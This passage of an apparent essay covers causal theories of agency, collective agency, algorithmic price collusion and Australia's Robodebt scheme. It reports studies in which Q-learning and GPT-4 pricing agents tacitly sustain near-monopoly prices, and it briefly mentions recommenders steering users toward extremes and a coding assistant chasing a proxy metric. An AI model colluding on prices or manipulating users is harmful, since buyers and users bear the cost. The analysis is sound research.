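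Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If experimenters put the cheese on the right in only 10% of trials, going right succeeds 30% of the time, so a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

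In their example of a mouse seeking cheese on ice, Kenton and colleagues separate the events of one trial, such as where the mouse ends up, from the mechanisms that govern every trial: how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually is, and the mouse's own decision rule. An agent's decision rule responds to changes in the other mechanisms. To find out what the mouse wants, they cut one connection at a time. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. They also check that the decision rule stops responding when the mouse's choices have no effects, because a rule that still changed would be changing for some other reason.

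Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the change. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. An AI model that no longer learns is much like the thermostat, while the training process that produced it adapts. The coding assistant that pursued deployed pull requests would therefore count as an agent by itself only if it could find out, while working, that the effects of its actions had changed. Otherwise the agent is the assistant together with its training.

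This boundary matters in practice for recommendation systems, which may push users towards extreme views because that makes the users easier to predict. One proposed remedy rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes, so that changing those tastes doesn't increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks and therefore what the system recommends. By the causal test, the system is then still influencing its users in pursuit of a goal.

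Matt MacDermott and colleagues object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that the definition leaves open what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can draw essentially the same system with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in one drawing but not in the other. They also consider the procedure theoretical and not readily usable in practice. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the model includes.

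### When a simple model is faithful to a detailed one

Analysing groups requires two further tools, causal games and a theory of interventions in them. A causal game is a diagram of what influences what, in which some variables are decisions, each made by an agent with a goal. An intervention can have an indirect effect, because agents who learn of it may change their plans. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that some agents know about and others do not, as was the case in most dealings between DuPont and its neighbours.

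Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Paul Rubenstein, Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a simple model that fails this standard. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol combines two types, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart in opposite ways. A diet can raise the total by raising either type, so "raise total cholesterol" does not describe a single intervention with a predictable result.

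Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, whose *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines several kinds of abstraction, give an example in which abstraction works. In the version in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), 99 people in three groups vote on a petition. If advertisements affect everyone within a group equally, a model that tracks only the number of yes votes in each group, and not who cast them, can still predict how a new advertisement will affect the result.

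The test compares two routes to a prediction. An analyst can intervene in the detailed model, work out the result and then summarize it. Or the analyst can translate the intervention into the simple model's terms and work out the result there. The simple model is faithful if both routes give the same answer for every intervention that the analyst can translate. In symbols, the condition is

P(τ(V) after y) = P\*(V\* after ω(y))

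where V stands for the detailed variables, τ for the rule that summarizes them, y for an intervention and ω for the rule that translates it. V\* stands for the variables of the simple model, and P and P\* are the probabilities that the two models give. In practice the match is seldom exact, and Beckers and Halpern, with Frederick Eberhardt, developed a version that tolerates some error in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019).

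Jørgensen and colleagues combine the two tools. Their detailed model is a causal game with several agents, and their simple model may have fewer. If the simple model is faithful to the detailed one and one of its variables behaves like an agent, the people or machines that variable represents form a collective agent.

### Two parts that do not seek reward

Actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning, show how a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose the action that the critic rates highest. Together they pursue reward, though neither has reward as its own goal.

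Suppose such a system steers a robot into one of two corridors. The right corridor leads to a bright room 80% of the time and to a dark room otherwise, and the left corridor has the opposite odds. The robot finds a reward in the bright room 90% of the time and in the dark room 10% of the time. An accurate critic rates the right corridor at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the left one at 0.26, so the actor goes right. If engineers swap the rewards between the rooms, the critic's ratings swap too and the actor goes left. The actor would have kept going right if the critic's ratings had been held fixed.

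A model with one agent that maximizes reward predicts the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it does so for every setting of the odds and rewards, except for ties, which the model settles by a fixed rule. This resolves a puzzle raised by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A seemingly reasonable diagram with the critic as the only agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the rooms or the reward, although in any practical sense it is trying to do so. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent diagram as an alternative but did not prove that it was valid. A safety review that cleared the actor and the critic separately could miss the goal they pursue together.

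### Countries as agents

For a group of people, the criterion can yield a prediction in numbers. Let two countries, North and South, each choose a level of pollution q to maximize

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where Q is the total pollution of both. A measures the benefit of polluting, B the costs that rise with a country's own pollution, and D the damage from the total. Each country does best where a little more pollution would bring no further gain, which gives

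q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

Suppose that A/B is 10 and D/B is 0.5 in both countries. Adding the two equations gives Q = 10 − Q, so the total is 5 and each country emits 2.5. If a tax then lowers North's A/B to 6, the total falls to 4, with North emitting 3 − 2 = 1 and South emitting 5 − 2 = 3. Nothing has changed inside South, but it pollutes more because each extra unit does less damage when total pollution is lower. South's increase of 0.5 cancels a third of North's cut of 1.5. If South followed a fixed rule, it would have stayed at 2.5, so the prediction to test is that its emissions rise to 3.

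Jørgensen and colleagues simulated a larger version with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each citizen has a utility function of the same form, with their own values of A, B and D, and the citizens of each country vote on its pollution. The interventions reduce individual citizens' taste for pollution, as taxes or campaigns might. To build the simple model, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated D/B for each country and trained a neural network to predict each country's new A/B from the citizens' new preferences. They then tested the model on 500 interventions that were not in the network's training data. The baseline prediction was that the interventions would not change pollution.

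| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

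The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting was certain in advance, apart from the network's small errors. That rule maximizes the sum of the citizens' utilities, which has the same form as the utility of a single country. The result for median voting is more informative, because under that rule nobody in the simulation maximizes anything on a country's behalf.

However, a good fit is easier to get than it looks, because the network sets A/B for all five countries using the changes to all 1,000 citizens. Once the D/B values are fixed, some choice of five A/B values will reproduce any five pollution levels exactly. The low error therefore shows that a network can learn how the outcome of the vote depends on preferences, but it is weaker evidence that the countries respond to one another as agents. A stricter test would change preferences only in North, hold South's A/B fixed and check whether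 South's pollution rises by the predicted amount. Jørgensen and colleagues used interventions of that type to estimate D/B, but the errors in the table come from interventions in all the countries at once.

The failure under a random dictator is also ambiguous. Once the lots are drawn, each country pursues its dictator's goal and fits the one-agent model perfectly. But the network cannot predict a single level of pollution without knowing who will be drawn. The formal criterion compares whole probability distributions, but the simulation scores single predictions, so the result shows that such a country is hard to predict, not that it has no aims.

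### A shared goal is neither necessary nor enough

The citizens in the simulation disagree about pollution, but their countries can still behave like agents. Conversely, two agents that share a goal may not behave like one agent, as Jørgensen and colleagues show. For example, two workshops must each choose between an old screw standard and a new one. They earn 1 if both use the old standard, 2 if both use the new one and nothing if they differ. If each workshop picks the best reply to the other's current choice, both may keep the old standard indefinitely, because switching alone earns nothing. One agent choosing for both would always take the new standard, so the one-agent model misses this possible outcome. The model becomes accurate if each workshop instead assumes that the other will match its choice.

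The procedure in *Discovering Agents* would treat a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider a mistake. The workshops suggest that this mistake matters because an AI developer could give every AI in a company the same correct goal and the company could still fail to achieve it.

### Trivial agents and parts that never adjust

Any test of this kind has to deal with a trivial way of passing. A constant utility function gives every outcome the same value, so all behaviour counts as rational. Even a brick can then be described as an agent that is indifferent to everything, and the description is never wrong because it makes no predictions.

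Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same information in at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the brick, but not things that change without any purpose. For example, soil drains more slowly after lorries have packed it down, so it would still pass if it were assigned a constant utility function. Kenton and colleagues' check would exclude the soil, because it would pack down just the same if its drainage affected nothing. Anyone applying the criterion should also name a specific goal beforehand and see whether it predicts anything.

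Proposition 16 in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. It assumes that the simple model is faithful and that every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one that somebody could make in the detailed model. It then requires two things:

- Every part of the group has a fixed rule of behaviour, which stays the same whatever changes elsewhere.
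- The simple model keeps all the distinctions in the information that the group acts on.

The proof takes any two sets of circumstances in the simple model and identifies the interventions in the detailed model that produce them. The parts follow the same rules in both cases, so they respond to the same information in the same way. The simple model keeps all that information, so the group also responds in the same way. A group that never changes how it responds to information is at most a trivial agent.

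The condition about information is needed because, without it, a change in what a group receives can look like a change in its policy. For example, an office's clerks might approve every short form and reject every long one, while an analyst's model records only that a form arrived. If a new law makes forms shorter, the approval rate rises, and the office seems to have changed its policy even though the clerks are following the same rule.

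The proposition could help to show that a group of AI systems has not become an agent, but it applies only to parts that never adjust. It does not cover language-model agents that read one another's messages and change their plans. Adjustment also does not prove that a group is an agent, since parts that adjust may still fail to form one, as the two workshops can.

### When a group's verdict differs from its members'

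The voting rules in the simulation show that the same citizens can form quite different groups. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that the same holds for opinions. In one of its examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if they believe that the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

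| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the employees vote directly on whether to give up the pay rise, they unanimously reject the sacrifice. If they vote on each reason and let the results decide, the company gives up the pay rise against the judgment of every employee. If they vote on all four questions, the company accepts the three reasons but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, even though each employee's own opinions are consistent. List and Pettit prove that the problem affects any procedure that resembles majority voting in certain respects. To remain consistent, a group must sometimes overrule a majority of its members.

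A group's attitudes can therefore differ from its members', so knowing every employee's opinions is not enough to predict what the company will do. *Group agency and social ontology*, List's summary of his later work with Pettit, concludes that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and aims to groups, but that group agency still has foundations in individuals.

Those individuals can also make the one-agent model fail. Suppose the company votes on reasons, and employee 1, who expects to lose, says that the danger is not serious. This changes the majority on that question, and the employees keep the pay rise. No one's opinion of the danger has changed, but someone who treated the company as a single reasoner would conclude that it had changed its mind. An observer would have to look at the members to understand the vote.

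### Firms and markets

To apply the criterion to DuPont, an analyst would choose a few variables, such as the chance of punishment, the cost of the incinerator and the amount of C8 released. The one-agent model assumes that the company maximizes profit, so it predicts that DuPont would have installed the incinerator once punishment seemed likely enough. The baseline model assumes that the company carries on as before. The analyst cannot tell from DuPont's history which model is better, because nobody changed the chance of punishment in 1984 and watched what followed. Comparing similar plants before and after a change in the law would come closer to settling this, provided that their managers knew of the change.

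A firm might pass this test for pollution and fail it for hiring or research, so we don't first have to settle whether companies are coherent overall. The single-agent model also has to predict the firm's behavior better than we would expect by chance if its departments were acting separately. Otherwise the goal attributed to the firm is just a label for what its business heads decided.

Markets are a harder case, because buyers and sellers want opposite things from a deal, but Jørgensen and colleagues mention them as groups that may seem to act as one. In the standard economic model of perfect competition, the quantity traded is the one that maximizes the combined gains of buyers and sellers. A single imaginary agent with that goal would respond to a rise in the price of steel just as the market does, by making less and using other materials. It would not respond if factory fumes became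 more poisonous to people who neither buy nor sell, unless somebody made the factories pay. Real markets may depart from this model, for instance where a few large sellers hold back supply to keep prices up. The one-agent model may then predict badly, even though each seller is plainly an agent and the fumes still affect people near the factories.

Harm can occur without an agent at any level. Consider a chain of dams along a river, each with a gate that opens when the water reaches a set height. After heavy rain, the upper dams release water into lower ones that are already full, and a town floods. Each gate would open at the same height even if floods did more damage, so no gate is an agent. The chain as a whole is not a non-trivial agent either, as long as the model records all the water levels that the gates respond to. If the dams' engineers are still at work, an analyst could include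 them in the model and find an agent that resets the gates after a flood, but if their company closed years ago, there is nobody to include. Looking for a goal in the dams would not help prevent the next flood, but changing the height at which one gate opens might. The other gates would keep their settings, whereas South responded to North's cut by polluting more.

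## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Unlike the dam gates, sellers in a market adjust to one another, and many now use software to do it. In a 2015 sample of best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices. Economists worry that such programs could keep prices above the competitive level even though nobody has agreed to this or told the programs to do it. Buyers would be harmed even though each program was doing what its owner wants.

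### Why two sellers gain by not competing

Suppose that two sellers have no costs and that each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r its rival's. A seller that raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales, and its rival picks up one of them. The seller's profit is

p(10 − 2p + r)

which is highest at p = (10 + r)/4. If both sellers follow this rule, each charges 3.33, sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2. This is the competitive outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its price alone. If both charge 5 instead, each sells only 5 units but earns 25. A single owner of both businesses would charge the same, so 5 is also the monopoly price.

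Buyers lose 19.4 in total, while the two sellers together gain 5.6. Buyers pay 1.67 extra on each of the ten units they still buy, and they go without another 3.33 units they would have bought at the lower price.

Sellers who think only of today cannot keep the price at 5. When the rival charges 5, a seller does best at 3.75, which brings in 28.1 instead of 25. But if the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the seller has gained 3.1 once and loses 2.8 in every later period. Holding the price at 5 is worthwhile if

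δ ≥ (28.1 − 25)/(28.1 − 22.2) = 0.53

where δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. High prices therefore require sellers who care about the future and who can remember what their rivals did.

### How trial and error leads to high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could arrive at such behaviour by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. After each action it updates one score:

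new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how much weight new experience gets. The program usually takes the action with the highest score, but it sometimes tries one at random, and it does this less often over time.

In the main experiment, two programs each chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program stored only the two prices from the previous period, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 scores, one for each price in each situation. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and a session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

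They measured the result as a profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across all the learning settings they tried, and 85% in the one they examined most closely. A gain of 85% would give each of the two sellers above a profit of 24.6, at a price of about 4.35.

Programs that had failed to learn might also charge high prices. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs whose pricing had stabilized and forced one to cut its price for a single period. Its rival then cut its own price, and after a short price war both programs gradually returned to their old prices, mostly within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money overall. After a small cut, both programs went below the cut price, as one would expect if they were punishing the cut but not if prices were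 just drifting back to their old level. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or gave little weight to future profits, they priced close to the competitive level.

The two programs punished price cuts as a cartel would, but a single agent maximizing joint profit is a poor model of the pair. Such an agent would shift sales towards the seller with lower costs. In the simulations with unequal costs, the less efficient seller instead received a disproportionate share of the gains, which reduced total profit.

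The main practical objection is that the programs learn very slowly. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, though, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination had been specific to the old partner. The profit gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its former level.

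### Petrol stations in Germany

Real markets are harder to study because firms rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, but no list of which stations had bought the software. They therefore looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

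Well-managed stations might be more likely both to buy pricing software and to earn higher margins. To separate the software's effect from that of good management, the study predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. These estimates come from the working paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021).

| Stations in the postcode area | Who adopted | Change in the average margin |
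|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No statistically significant change |
| Two or more | The station in question | 0.9 cents a litre higher |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | 3.2 cents a litre higher, or about 38% |

Stations without local rivals did not gain, as they should have if the software had merely forecast demand better. In two-station markets, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Harrington (2024) reports that the published study extends the main result to markets with three stations, and quotes its finding that margins there rise only if all the stations adopt the software.

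The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version by Assad put the increase for two adopters at 28%. A greater problem is that the study infers adoption from pricing behaviour, and one of its three signs, the speed of reaction to rivals, is part of how stations compete. If a brand told its managers to match rivals faster, its stations could look like adopters without any new software, and the faster matching might raise their margins. The cluster of changes in mid-2017 makes this less likely as a general explanation, but does not rule it out for any particular station.

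Even if the software did raise margins, it may not have learned to do so by itself. Harrington notes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Rival stations may therefore have had the same supplier, whose designers could have made the software less likely to undercut competitors. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands they mention.

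### Language models as sellers

A language model has learned from a great deal of text, so a firm can use one to set prices without years of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They told each agent in everyday language that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. Each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and it could write notes for its next turn. The researchers did not tell it the demand formula or that its competitor was a machine, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

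The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. One version repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Agents set prices above the competitive level under both versions, and their total profits under the first were close to those of a monopoly. Under the experiment's demand formula, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Agents given the second version charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods.

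The agents often wrote in their notes about the danger of a price war. To test whether such text affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, erased an agent's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Both effects were small, and erasing the notes may account for part of them, but their opposite directions suggest that the content of the sentence mattered.

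More capable models have not removed the problem. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, the average price was about 1.8. They also point out that an honest shopkeeper could learn little about this risk by asking the model. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the reply was that it would not.

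But real competitors seldom use identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers using DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. They called agents patient if their instructions set a long horizon for profit, and short-sighted if the horizon was short.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
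| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

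Most of these differences made high prices harder to sustain, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The result for short-sighted agents is hard to reconcile with one of Fish and colleagues' checks, in which telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit hardly changed prices. The agents even mentioned price wars more often in their notes, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. Setting an agent's time horizon seems to work differently from telling it to prefer earlier profit, so it would be unwise to predict an agent's prices from what its instructions appear to mean.

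The way a firm connects the model to the market can also affect whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which two sellers offer an identical product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Language-model agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a price every period could keep prices high. Other agents received only a summary and gave a range of prices with probabilities every 25 periods. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

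Bichler and colleagues also tested seven older learning methods in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million periods, 25 pairings had ended near the competitive price, which suggests that high prices are far from inevitable. But the seven methods did not include Q-learning, for which Calvano and colleagues had still found a profit gain above 77% with identical products. The risk of high prices therefore depends partly on which methods firms use, and there is little public information about that.

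### What competition law can reach

Liability under competition law mostly depends on an agreement. Two shopkeepers who meet and fix a price break the law, but authorities usually tolerate it if each keeps prices high in the hope that the other will too. Calvano and colleagues attribute this leniency to two things: such tacit collusion is thought to be very difficult for humans to achieve, and a remedy is hard to devise. Learning programs weaken the first reason. They also leave no meeting or message for an investigator to find, and their owners may not know what strategy they have learned.

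Programs are in one respect easier to investigate than people, because an authority could demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated market. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that a test of a language model would have to reproduce the information the agent receives and how often it acts, as well as the model and its instructions. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so firms cannot expect to avoid responsibility by pleading ignorance.

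The best-known American case concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters began suing in 2022, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped those landlords keep rents artificially high. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 property companies will pay $359.9 million. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the case against RealPage continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The order quoted in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, dismisses the action only for the defendants who settled, although the article's headline suggests that the litigation is over.

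RealPage has also settled with the Justice Department, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the agreement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admits no wrongdoing but must stop using confidential data to help landlords set rents. North Carolina's case was still active after the approval, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states nothing to sue over, but a group of states disputes this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

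The alleged scheme involved conduct that the law could target, since landlords had contracts with one company and gave it private data. A ban on sharing such data would not affect two independent programs that track each other's public prices. German petrol stations, for example, have had to report price changes in real time since 2013 so that motorists can find the cheapest fuel. Keppo and colleagues see their result on access to data as support for the government's theory in the RealPage case. But only one of the two sellers in their experiment had less data, whereas the settlement restricts what the software can use for all its customers.

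### When better alignment raises prices

The first question of the replacement test is whether the harm remains if every AI does what its principal wants. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, it does. The owner's goal, stated before any sales, was long-run profit, and the agents met it by earning nearly as much as a monopoly would. Better single-single alignment can increase the harm. A short-sighted agent serves such an owner badly, but replacing two short-sighted agents with two patient ones would, on Keppo and colleagues' figures, raise prices from about the competitive level to 22% above it.

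An owner might also have a written policy against collusion. Such a policy could make a difference if the agent received it, because Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But a policy that forbids only agreements with competitors would not help, because these agents can hold the price at 5 without making any.

The second question is whether the harm remains when the same AI is put in different surroundings. Here the evidence favours the system as the unit of analysis. With Q-learning programs, the average profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Patient language-model agents priced only 3% above the competitive level with five sellers, although buyers fared worse with three than with two. A merger authority could therefore affect the outcome without inspecting any model. Unlike DuPont, the sellers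 need not hide anything. Even if every price is public, buyers may be unable to tell whether prices are high because of costs or because no seller will risk undercutting the others.

### What alignment with society would ask of an owner

From society's point of view, these agents are aligned with the wrong party. An agent aligned with society would count the buyers' losses as well as its owner's profit, and would not keep prices high. But it could put its owner out of business. In the example with two sellers, the price that maximizes the combined gains of buyers and sellers is the cost of production, which is zero. The owner would then earn nothing, and a business with any rent to pay would close. The remaining seller would face demand of 15 − 1.5p and would charge 5, so buyers would again pay the monopoly price and have less choice.

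A less drastic rule would have the agent charge the competitive price of 3.33 whatever its rival does. The rival then earns the most by also charging 3.33, so in this example one such agent is enough to bring both prices down. The agent's owner earns 22.2, 11% less than the 25 it could earn at high prices.

To follow this rule, however, the agent must know the competitive price, and to work that out it needs to know demand and both firms' costs. Fish and colleagues' agents did not have the demand formula, and many real sellers don't have one either. The rule is also stricter than the law, which generally lets a human seller keep a price high and hope the rival does the same. Owners would therefore be paying for software that gives up profit they may legally earn.

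A legislature could require every seller to use such an agent, but that would change the rules of the market as well as the AI. A developer could instead build the restraint into all the pricing agents it sells. Its customers could then switch to a less restrained product, which would put the developer under the same pressure as the sellers. Competition can therefore change the models as well as the prices they set.

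## Robodebt: harm from an automated bureaucracy

A welfare department, unlike a seller of pricing software, has no competitors that the people it pays could turn to. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a computer program to claim money back from people who had received benefits, many of whom owed nothing. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, designed and ran it. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and had to advise on what the law required.

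The program compared two records of a person's income, divided one of them by a number of fortnights and calculated a debt. It had no goals, did not learn, and would have kept calculating debts the same way whatever the effect on people. It was no more an agent than the dam gates were, so the case involved no misaligned AI.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. In her overview (in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023), Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

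### How averaging created a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had paid over longer periods, often a whole financial year. Unless the recipient supplied better information, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over every fortnight in the period.

Suppose someone is on benefits for 13 fortnights and then works for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each. They earn A$26,000 for the year, so averaging makes it seem that they earned A$1,000 every fortnight. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

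| | Each fortnight on benefits | Each fortnight in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$150 | None claimed |

The person seems to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. DHS could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435, although the true debt is zero. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only half the year, the same division would have given A$2,000 for each fortnight in work and no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

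The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts that the Royal Commission put at A$1.751 billion. These sums probably overlap. The report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Other counts of the people affected are higher. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 450,000, and the magazine Eureka Street reports 526,000. Eureka Street also put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565.2 million by 2023.

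Recipients also sued for compensation. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. After an appeal, the government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland described this as potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it on 23 June 2026, together with A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be about A$3,800. Some will wait until at least mid-2028 because the lawyers have to assess their losses individually.

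### From a savings target to a demand for money

The Liberal-National Coalition had won the 2013 election with debt reduction as a high priority, and its government wanted savings. In January 2015, Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services and a future prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". DHS officials had found 866,857 cases from three financial years in which tax records did not match the income a person had declared. They proposed to pursue all of them, for gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 a case.

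Until then, DHS had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Its officials now assumed that reviewing the rest would also recover a lot of money. But a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had probably already found most of the money in the cases they had picked. Like the coding assistant's deployed pull requests, discrepancies were easy to count but a poor measure of the result people cared about.

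The next obstacle was the law. According to LSJ, a journal for lawyers, DSS received advice in November 2014 that averaging did not accord with the legislation. In February 2015 DHS officials told Morrison that the scheme would need a change in the law, and he agreed that the two departments should work on one. Eleven days later officials had a draft proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was necessary. They had left out averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. Holmes noted that an honest bill would have had to change the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public.

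DHS then moved the burden of proof to recipients, who had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have expected most people not to reply. Many had moved house or did not understand the letter. People who replied could also make a mistake by confirming a correct annual figure, because nobody had warned them that the program would spread it over weeks when they had not worked. By late January 2017, the online system had produced debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

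In earlier years a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if doubts remained, asked the employer for details. The predicted savings depended on removing that work. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to force people online, and told its officers to send callers there too. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of cases it used to review in a year. It had not properly evaluated the pilot or tested the screens on users. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. DHS eventually had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

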